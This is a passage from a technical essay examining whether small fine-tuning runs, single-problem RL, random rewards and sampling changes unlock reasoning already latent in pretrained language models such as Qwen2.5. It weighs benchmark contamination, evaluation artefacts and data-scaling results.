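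The s1 and LIMO datasets have about as many examples as LIMA but roughly seven times as many tokens. According to *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), s1's examples contain about 5,000 tokens each and LIMO's about 7,100, which makes between five and six million tokens per dataset. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain 750,000 tokens in total.

### The same examples on an older model

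Ye and colleagues tested the activation claim in one experiment by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier model with the same architecture and number of weights as Qwen2.5, on the same 817 examples. It scored only 10.0% on AIME24, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5, and about 60% on MATH500, against 94.8%. They attribute the gap to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. In a revised version of the paper, which used 800 examples, the AIME24 scores were 9.2% and 63.3%.

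This comparison is useful because it helps estimate how likely a model without the skill is to improve, which the number of examples alone doesn't show. If Qwen1.5 can stand in for such a model, that chance looks low for these examples. The 817 traces were not enough to make every model of this size good at competition mathematics, so Qwen2.5 must already have had something that Qwen1.5 lacked.

The experiment can't show what caused the difference between the two models. Pretraining improved between the two releases, but post-training very probably did too, and the developers had already post-trained both models before Ye and colleagues began. Qwen2.5 also came out later, so its training data was more likely to include AIME24 problems or close copies of them. Fine-tuning the two base models on the same examples would remove the effect of earlier post-training, and testing on newer problems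 would reduce the risk that either model had already seen them.

Even if pretraining explains the whole gap between Qwen2.5 and Qwen1.5, Qwen2.5 may have already had the skill, or it may have known enough mathematics to learn a new way of working from 817 demonstrations that helped Qwen1.5 little. The control shows that the examples weren't sufficient on their own, but they could still have taught Qwen2.5 a large part of the skill.

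The revised paper's results for different model sizes raise the same problem. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of five sizes on the same 800 examples. The model with 3 billion weights scored 2.5% on AIME24, and the one with 72 billion scored 68.3%. Larger models usually have more latent skill and also learn more from each example.

### A student that had already had post-training

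Both teams started from the same instruct model. Muennighoff and colleagues describe it as an "off-the-shelf pretrained model", and both papers call it the base model, meaning only that their own fine-tuning began from it. It was not a base model in the sense used here, because it had already been post-trained, quite possibly on data that included step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. It solved about four in five of the MATH500 problems before either team fine-tuned it.

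So neither study tested whether the skill came from pretraining. At best, they show that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had most of what it needed before the thousand examples. Some of that could have come from its earlier post-training, which may have used far more than a thousand examples. A supporter of the SAH can't assume that this earlier post-training added little, because that is the claim at issue.

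Most work of this kind also fails to show what a thousand examples would do to a base model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, compares models trained with SFT on reasoning traces. Only DeepSeek's distilled models and one other project started from Qwen2.5 base models, while the rest used the stronger instruct versions. DeepSeek's distilled models had about 800,000 training examples, so they are weak evidence of what a thousand would do.

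### Thirty problems and two starting scores

Each of the 30 AIME24 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means 15 correct answers instead of 8. Budget forcing added two more. A score of 15 out of 30 is consistent with a true success rate of about a third to two thirds. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with a variant trained on their larger pool of questions, the 95% interval for the difference on AIME24 ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

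The evidence for a gain on MATH500 is stronger. The increase from 84.0% to 92.6% means 43 more correct answers out of 500, which is very unlikely to be chance. But the gain is smaller, and the student already solved most of the problems before fine-tuning.

The two papers also report different scores for the student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On AIME24, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% and Ye and colleagues measured 16.5%. Part of the gap may come from how they ran the test. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, always choosing the most probable token, while Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem with some randomness. The scores also differ by 4.6 points on MATH500, which suggests that prompts or grading may have differed too.

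LIMO's gain on AIME24 is about 41 points from its own starting score but only about 30 from the starting score reported in s1. Without budget forcing, the two models finished only 7 points apart, so most of the apparent advantage of LIMO's 817 examples over s1's 1,000 comes from LIMO's lower starting score.

### Longer answers account for part of the gain

Budget forcing raised s1's AIME24 score by almost 7 points without changing its weights. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried telling the model in the prompt how many tokens or steps to use, or to think for a long or short time. The best scores from those methods were between 36.7% and 40.0%. The same weights could therefore appear mediocre or strong at mathematics depending on how the researchers controlled the length of the model's reasoning.

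Ye and colleagues agree that length matters. They consider the extra computation at test time necessary for their result because it gives the model room to apply what it knows. They also found that training on higher-quality solutions led to longer answers with more words like "wait" and "maybe".

Perhaps the examples mainly taught the student to keep working, a habit simple enough that a few hundred demonstrations could plausibly teach it. The higher score would then mostly reflect what the student could already do when given more time. This is probably the best version of the activation argument, because it explains why half the training answers could be wrong and why training on mathematics helped with science.

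One result from s1 complicates the view that fine-tuning draws out a latent ability. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the model before fine-tuning up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, but it still did worse than the fine-tuned model did with one long trace. This doesn't settle whether the ability was latent, because voting hides correct answers that appear in only a few attempts. A better measure would be the share of problems the model solved at least once.

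Longer reasoning traces aren't better in themselves. When the researchers repeatedly sampled answers from the fine-tuned model until one was shorter than a set length, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. Their explanation is that short traces tend to be ones in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. Forcing the model to continue can still rescue a bad start.

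### Other models and later tests

Other researchers have found similar gains with larger datasets. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that training on 16,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised the average score of a 32B Qwen instruct model from 54.2% to 69.4%. The paper calls that a small amount of data, but it's 16 times what s1 used. Both started from a Qwen instruct model.

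Evidence from other model families is thinner. The study of distillation data mentioned earlier fine-tuned instruct versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral on the s1 and LIMO datasets, but to detect what a model had trained on, not to measure gains in reasoning. *CHIMERA* (2026) describes a compact synthetic dataset that improved an 8B Llama-based model on most benchmarks, and also improved two Qwen models. All three were already reasoning models, and the Llama one had learned from R1's traces, so the result is weak evidence about latent capability in an ordinary model. It does suggest that good examples can do more than get a model to write long traces, because these models already wrote them.

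Soon after LIMO's release, its 817-example model was tested on the 2025 AIME, whose problems did not exist when Qwen2.5 was trained. The project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), reports a score of 44.6%, against 57.1% on the 2024 edition. The drop could reflect a harder exam, less exposure to similar problems, or noise from having only 30 questions. The 2025 score is still far above Qwen2.5's score on the 2024 problems before fine-tuning.

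The most careful later comparison is *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested many open models under the same settings. One part of the study used 120 problems from four competitions held in 2024 and 2025, with 80 answers per problem. LIMO-v2, the successor that the LIMO team trained on 800 new examples, got 53.5% of its answers right but found a correct answer at least once for 82.5% of the problems, so it solved many problems only some of the time.

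The study also tested the original LIMO and s1.1, which followed s1 and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions across 14 fields, LIMO scored 65.6% and s1.1 scored 64.2%, both below the 67.1% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they started from. The SAH predicts this, since a thousand mathematics and science examples shouldn't add general knowledge. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, LIMO scored 74.4% and s1.1 scored 41.5%, compared with 56.5% for the starting model. The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find one in the expected form, so formatting could explain some of both changes.

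Models have improved a lot since early 2025. In Hariri and colleagues' test on the 120 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with an eighth as many weights as LIMO-v2, scored 66.6%, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 75.6%. Both had much more extensive post-training, including RL, but they also had newer pretraining, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. On a separate set of 186 problems from 2025 and 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 83.1% of its answers right, writing about 34,000 tokens for each. The thousand-example models showed that a short fine-tuning run could match the o1-preview of 2024 on mathematics, but they left a lot of room for improvement, and much of the later gain may have come from the training they skipped.

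## Gains from one example or none

The thousand or so traces behind s1 and LIMO came mostly from stronger models, so they could have taught the student model something new as well as elicited what it already had. In 2025, researchers removed nearly all of that content by training a model on a single problem, rewarding its answers at random, or keeping its weights fixed and changing only the decoding method. Scores on competition mathematics still rose by 20 points or more. The source of these gains must already have been in the weights, but it may not have been mathematical skill, because some of the models had probably been trained on the test questions.

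### One problem, two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model whose pretraining favoured mathematics, on a single geometry problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after RL on a pool of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after RL on the full pool.

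The training algorithm was GRPO, the usual choice for this kind of RL. At each step, the software makes 128 copies of the problem, and the model writes eight answers to each copy. A program gives an answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final result matches the recorded one and 0 if it doesn't, then compares it with the other answers in its group of eight:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

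Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable.

The model made 1,024 attempts per step, and the program marked every one. Training on the geometry problem gave its best average after 2,000 steps, or about two million marked attempts. The run on 1,209 problems used the same number of attempts per step, so using one problem reduced the variety of questions but not the amount of feedback. An SFT example is a fixed piece of text, whereas an RL problem can generate as much training text as the developers' computing power allows. A cutoff based on the number of examples would therefore count an RL run with millions of training signals as training on one example.

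Even so, the result is good evidence that the capability was latent, because the model wrote all the text it learned from, and each mark of right or wrong gave it at most one bit of information. Another problem that worked well asks for the speed of the wind given its pressure on a sail. The model could already do everything except reliably take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7. The dataset's recorded answer was 12.8, so the grading program marked the more accurate answer wrong. This problem seems unlikely to teach number theory, yet training on it raised scores in all seven subject areas of MATH500.

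Wang and colleagues also found that much of the gain did not depend on rewards. GRPO training often includes an entropy term, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more of the possible next tokens. Training on the sail problem with this term alone raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, nearly three quarters of the gain from the geometry problem.

Part of the explanation is that the untrained model often gave no answer. On one test problem it restated the question, wrote ".Highlight" repeatedly, and stopped without a result. Wang and colleagues accept that training on some of their single problems may mainly have fixed such failures, and that much of the gain from the full pool also came from fixing them. Qwen's instruct version of the model scored 73.4% before any further training, and RL on one problem added only 1.2 points. Training on a single problem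 seems to have given the base model roughly what ordinary post-training had already given the instruct version.

Wang and colleagues found their best problems by first training on the whole pool of 1,209 for 500 steps and ranking each problem by how much the model's accuracy on it varied, so the ranking uses information from the whole pool. The ranking mattered less than one might expect, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried singly, including some from the bottom of the ranking, each added at least 28 points on MATH500. Of the two exceptions, one had a wrong recorded answer and the other was too hard. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the paper reports each run at the point in training where it did best on the test benchmarks.

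A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several disciplines worked better than any naturally occurring one.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of meaningless rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger base model from the same family, with GRPO for 300 steps on a large set of problems, changing only the rule for giving a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

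| An answer earns a reward if it | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 |
| matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| matches a wrong answer that the untrained model favours | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

Coin tosses ought to teach a model nothing. The average value of $A_i$ is zero whatever the answer, so upward and downward pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to a safety feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move the probability of a token. Leaving out the entropy term and other extras, which they did not use, the algorithm maximises

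$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and "clip" holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once $\rho$ passes 1.2, lucky answers stop pushing the token up while unlucky ones still push it down, so on average it falls back. Below 0.8 the opposite happens. A token that started at 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. A token that started at 85% would reach it at 102%, which is impossible, so the downward correction never applies to it. Over many steps, the model does more of whatever it was already most likely to do. When Shao and colleagues switched off the clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although individual runs sometimes rose or fell by chance.

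Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about a third of the time or less for its answers in ordinary prose. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%.

To check that the code was responsible, they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model did not already tend to solve problems with code. Their blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that nonetheless added 19.4 points to the Qwen model's score.

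Correct rewards seem to have done more. With them, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model's prose reasoning became more accurate, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that it was learning. The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* describes RL at this scale as triggering latent abilities. The abstract of the 2026 conference version adds that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The two descriptions are compatible, since bringing out an existing habit adds no capability.

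### Better sampling from unchanged weights

The most direct test of latent capability involves no training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how a model picks its answer. Ordinary sampling chooses each token at random according to its probability, and low-temperature sampling favours the more probable tokens at every step. Karan and Du instead favour the more probable whole answers. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an answer $x$, they sample in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 4$, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to be sampled.

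Lowering the temperature and sharpening the distribution over whole answers can favor different answers. Suppose a model writes "ab" 40% of the time and "ba" and "bb" 30% of the time each. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of the first letter separately, and since "b" starts with 60%, the model then begins with "b" 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers with the same exponent makes it write "ab" 61% of the time. In a mathematics problem, "b" might be a tempting first step that leads to many different mediocre solutions.

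Nobody can calculate $p(x)^{\alpha}$ for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software replaces the old text $x$ with the rewritten text $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

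where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$.

4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

No step in the procedure checks whether the answer is right. On MATH500, the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | After RL on mathematics |
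|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement, so most of the apparent shortfall came from the randomness of ordinary sampling. The method also raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 32.9% to 57.3%, compared with 53.7% after RL on mathematics. Karan and Du call all three models base models, but Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is an instruct model. RL on mathematics also barely helped it, so its results are weak evidence of how sampling compares with successful RL.

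Vergara-Browne and colleagues group this result with prompting, as evidence for the SAH obtained without changing the weights. It is stronger evidence of latency than any fine-tuning experiment, since there were no examples from which the model could have learned. But the method can only find answers that already have a high probability under the model, and these could be memorised solutions as well as reasoned ones.

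### Whether the models had seen the questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorisation by giving models only the first part of each question. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, and its continuations contained the right answer for 53.6% of all the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. When one prompt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and correctly answered 7.

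The ability disappeared on recent problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the truncated LiveMathBench questions released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models, and answered 2% of them correctly. It completed 6 of the 30 AIME24 questions and none of the AIME25 questions. The larger Qwen2.5 model behind s1 and LIMO may have had the same exposure to MATH500 and AIME24.

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards work by getting models to retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 operations, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. With accurate rewards, it improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on the 5-operation problems, and even that improvement faded on the 10-operation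 ones.

This shows that random rewards don't help with everything, but it is a weaker test of the Python explanation. Long arithmetic expressions are hard because they require accurate calculation, and a model that can't run its code gains little from writing the calculation as code. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which a model reciting stored answers could not do. However, it stopped using code when they retold the same questions as a different story, so its use of code may have depended on familiar wording.

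*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by locating layers in a Qwen model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had started to use Python, or had begun to give a final answer instead of running on, would produce the same pattern.

Scores on other benchmarks suggest that memorisation explains only part of the gains. Given the first 60% of each of the 272 university-level science problems in Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of only one. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, RL on the sail problem raised the model's best score on Minerva from 11.0% to 32.7%, a gain of 59 correct answers that recall can't account for.

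Some of these gains may come from underestimated starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in seven popular RL papers, including those on one-example training and spurious rewards, with official and standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported scores before RL that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the model after RL did worse than the original model did when tested properly. They attribute the low scores to unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and length limits, and to answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Wu and colleagues similarly found that putting questions in Qwen's standard chat format sharply lowered the base models' scores. Such errors don't weaken the case for latent capability, and may even strengthen it, but they mean that RL contributed less than the reported gains suggest.

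### Newer problems and other model families

On the 2025 AIME, which postdates all the models that Shao and colleagues tested, correct rewards clearly beat the other kinds. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, whereas random rewards had added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. As with LIMO's lower score on the 2025 exam, harder problems and noise may explain some of the difference. Still, the gains that did not depend on informative rewards were largest on questions the model had most likely seen.

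The gains also shrank or vanished outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models in the same way, and the Llama and OLMo models almost never gained from random or incorrect rewards. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. When the team repeated the one-problem experiment, it improved the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. Wang and colleagues had already seen a smaller effect on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where training on one problem raised the MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on the full pool raised it only to 43.2%, so the number of examples did not limit the gain.

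For the Qwen2.5 mathematics models, these experiments come close to ruling out that training supplied the skill, because rewards assigned by coin toss carry no mathematical information and a change in sampling involves no examples. They show that the existing weights could already produce better scores, through some mixture of finishing answers properly, writing Python, choosing probable text and recalling known questions. Only part of that mixture would carry over to a new problem. In Bayesian terms, contamination raises the probability of a gain when the skill is absent, even if the training signal is pure noise.

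These results don't justify the same conclusion about another model. An evaluator who trained OLMo2 on one problem and saw no gain might conclude that it lacked the skill, even though correct rewards on more problems would have improved it. A model with no useful habit for training to amplify might need real instruction to reach a score that Qwen reached with random rewards. Which case applies depends on pretraining, and developers rarely publish enough about their data for an outsider to tell in advance.

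Newer base models offer more evidence that hard reasoning can be latent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base can solve difficult tasks without any demonstrations if they get many attempts, although successes may be rare. It also finds that the quality and length of demonstrations can change a base model's score substantially, so the choice of prompt remains a source of error even without fine-tuning.

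The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control and testing on several model families. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with random rewards gained 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The correct answers might account for the 7.7-point difference.

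## What happens beyond a thousand examples

If fine-tuning only unlocks a skill, a model's score should jump with the first few examples and then level off. LIMA's helpfulness grades did level off, but the grading scale had no criterion for correctness. On tests with right and wrong answers, scores have mostly kept rising well past a thousand examples, although each additional example adds less.

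### A power law in the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier where a dataset ran out. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding, following instructions, and "multihop" questions, which require a model to find one fact and use it to find another. They started from base models because developers had probably already trained the instruct versions on similar tasks. The s1 and LIMO studies are weaker in this respect because they fine-tuned a model that had already been through post-training.

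They report that accuracy on every task followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and task. A larger $b$ means a flatter curve.

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula predicts

$$P = 19.47 \times 1000^{1/7.66} \approx 48.0$$

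which is close to the 46.5% they measured. Doubling the data multiplies the predicted accuracy by $2^{1/7.66} \approx 1.095$, so 2,000 examples should give about 52.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. The next doubling adds another 5 points, but it takes 2,000 new examples instead of 1,000.

The formula can hold only over a limited range, because it predicts a score of zero for the base model and more than 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. A power law never levels off, but each curve has so few points that a formula that does level off might fit about as well. For Llama 3 8B on coding, $b$ is 23.43, so each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the predicted accuracy by only 1.03. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 raises it from 33% to 40%, which some people would call a plateau.

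Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the mathematics curve, because Raghavendra and colleagues found the same upward trend on GSM1k, a private benchmark of similar problems.

### Formatting errors and reasoning errors

To find out what the extra examples improved, the study used GPT-4o to label the wrong answers from the base model and from models trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Each wrong answer was checked for formatting and reasoning errors, and the mathematics answers were also checked for arithmetic errors. Improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. The formatting result fits the SAH, but the continued drop in reasoning errors still needs explaining under the hypothesis.

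Their statistical support for this is weaker than the pattern itself. Across the Llama 3 8B models, total mistakes on mathematics correlated slightly more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93), but with only four models, that difference means little. The gap was wider on the multihop questions, at 0.99 against 0.83.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with a model trained on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K-tuned model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging their answers to the same problems with the LIMA study's prompt, chose the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-tuned model's 0.24% of the time. The GSM8K data trains a model to answer in terse sub-questions and short calculations, which GPT-4o probably rated as less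 helpful. GPT-4o's choices matched accuracy better on multihop questions, where the model trained on that task was more accurate (36% against 21%) and won 57% of the comparisons to the LIMA-tuned model's 20%.

Both sides can use the mathematics result. LIMA's examples brought out far less than the model could do in mathematics, so an evaluator who relied on them would have badly underestimated the model. But a base model that solves almost half the problems after 1,000 examples fits the idea that much of the skill was already there. Raghavendra and colleagues call the SAH "at best, an over-simplification" and conclude that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities, because post-training can improve a model's reasoning or teach it to apply that reasoning effectively. A supporter of the SAH would accept that post-training can teach a model to apply its reasoning.

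### Facts from after pretraining

One of their experiments used knowledge that can't have been latent. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data for Llama 3 8B ended. For example, Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question is which artist had the most streamed song, and the multihop question is who that artist's father is.

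The base model answered 8 of the 100 direct questions and 12 of the multihop questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the 100 events, with the direct questions as prompts, raised those scores to 65 and 37. The gain on direct questions is memorisation, since the model trained on those same questions. The multihop gain is more interesting, because the model had to use the new facts in questions it had never seen.

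This is a real case of the safe-combination example, with a hundred facts instead of one.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran the same test on a model first trained on 2,700 questions in the step-by-step multihop style, about older facts. It scored 55 on the new multihop questions, compared with 37 for the base model. When they put the relevant event in the prompt instead of training on it, the first model scored 71 and the base model scored 34. The base model often failed to use a fact even when it was in the prompt, and training on a few thousand examples about other facts roughly doubled its score.

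### From a thousand reasoning traces to a million

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) looked for a performance plateau when training on long reasoning traces like those in s1 and LIMO. They had DeepSeek-R1 write traces for questions from many subjects, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on random samples of up to 500,000 traces. For comparison, they trained the same model on the s1 and LIMO examples. SuperGPQA is a broad test of academic subjects, like MMLU-Pro.

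| Training data | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 49.1% | 47.7% | 21.9% |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 34.0% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 23.9% |
| s1, 1,000 examples | 36.9% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 27.2% |
| Random, 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% | 56.6% | 27.3% |
| Random, 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% | 57.8% | 28.8% |
| Random, 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% | 59.8% | 31.2% |
| Random, 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% | 61.9% | 31.3% |

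Li and colleagues conclude that performance had not saturated at 500,000 examples. That holds for the first three tests, but SuperGPQA scores barely changed after 100,000. In another series, they kept only questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker model gave different answers. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 of those examples left scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro unchanged and lowered scores on SuperGPQA.

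The first 1,000 random examples produced between 38% and 63% of the total gain, depending on the test. A steady curve would produce a similar share, so this is weaker evidence of unlocking than it appears. If every tenfold increase in data added the same number of points, starting from a single example, the first 1,000 examples would account for 53% of the gain at 500,000. The scores rise a lot early on but show no obvious point at which unlocking ends and learning begins.

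In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) introduced OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on samples of different sizes and on the small, hand-curated sets from LIMO and s1.1. They report that their data beat the existing datasets across sizes on the 2025 AIME, recent programming problems and GPQA Diamond. With the full dataset, the model's score rose from 15.0% to 69.0% on the 2024 AIME, from 8.0% to 53.3% on the 2025 exam, and from 24.6% to 53.7% on GPQA Diamond. One score fell, from 12.7% to 10.2%, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The lack of improvement fits the SAH's claim that models gain almost all their knowledge in pretraining, though both scores are so low that the drop may mean nothing.

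Guha and colleagues released several datasets of increasing size. The same student model scored 14.3% on AIME24 after training on 17,000 examples, 29.3% after 114,000, 60.7% after 1 million and 69.0% after 1.2 million. These scores don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the questions and the teacher also changed. The last step added 8 points with only a fifth more data, so most of that improvement probably came from better examples. They also enlarged the final dataset by collecting many answers to each question, so it contains far fewer than 1.2 million different questions.

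### Agents, and a plateau that came from the data

Researchers have since extended the same approach from answering questions to using a computer. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on records of a stronger model working through software and command-line tasks. One of their tests was a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in software projects. They ran each task three times.

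| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 24.3% | 7.9% |
| 31,600 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | 39.7% | 10.9% |

Tripling the data from 10,000 to 31,600 examples added 2 points on the first test, about one standard error, and nothing on the second. The next tripling added 13 points, so a researcher who stopped at 31,600 examples could reasonably, but wrongly, have reported a plateau.

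The starting score probably understates what the untrained model can do. A model has to give its commands in the format that the surrounding software expects. When Raoof and colleagues tried more than one such program and kept the best result, untrained Qwen3-8B solved 13.2% of the full benchmark. Some of the gain from the first 10,000 examples therefore likely comes from learning the format, which a small amount of fine-tuning should teach.

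They also found a plateau, which they removed by making the data more varied. They first expanded a 32B student's dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by recording more attempts at the same tasks. Scores changed by +3 points on the SWE-bench sample and −2 on Terminal-Bench, both within the margin of error. They then had a language model rewrite one group of 997 questions into more than 21,000 differently worded versions, with no new underlying problems. When the dataset included these versions, the same increase in size added 7.7 and 5.0 points. The first plateau was therefore caused by the dataset, since the student could still improve with more varied examples.

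### Runs in which more data did not help

Muennighoff and colleagues chose s1's 1,000 training examples from a pool of 59,000. They also trained a model on the whole pool, which took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and made almost no difference to the scores. That model scored 53.3% on AIME24, 92.8% on MATH500 and 58.1% on GPQA Diamond, while s1 scored 50.0%, 93.0% and 57.6%.

The AIME24 interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion. The MATH500 interval is narrower, from 2.6 points worse to 2.2 points better, but a model at 93% has little room to improve. The full pool was also easier than the 1,000 selected questions. When choosing those, the researchers removed questions that either of two Qwen models, one of them the student itself, could already solve, which cut the pool from about 51,600 to 24,500. Much of the extra data therefore taught the student little. Their results table includes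 a 32B model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. It scored 72.6% on AIME24, and the researchers leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored lower after training on 15,000 examples than on 1,000, both drawn at random from the OpenThoughts data. They also tried attaching a short character sketch to each question, such as a jazz saxophonist who grows rooftop gardens, during training, testing, both or neither. Across all 16 combinations, the average score over four benchmarks was 69.5% with 1,000 examples and 58.6% with 15,000. Without any sketches, the averages were 68.8% and 59.6%.

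Huang and Guo suggest that more data of the same kind reinforces misleading patterns. Their training settings offer a simpler explanation. They describe 240 updates on 48 examples each, or 11,520 examples in total, which is more than 11 passes over the small dataset. If the larger run used the same settings, the model trained on about three quarters of the 15,000 examples once and never on the rest.

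Their comparison with earlier 32B models, however, favors larger datasets. LIMO's 817-example model scored 56.7% on AIME24 and 49.3% on AIME25, while a model trained on a million examples scored 76.7% and 58.7%. One of their own models, trained on 1,000 examples, matched the million-example model on AIME24 and beat it on AIME25, but it was the best of 16 combinations, and each exam has only 30 problems. Their plain 1,000-example model scored 63.7% and 50.0%.

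### Student size, training steps and data mix

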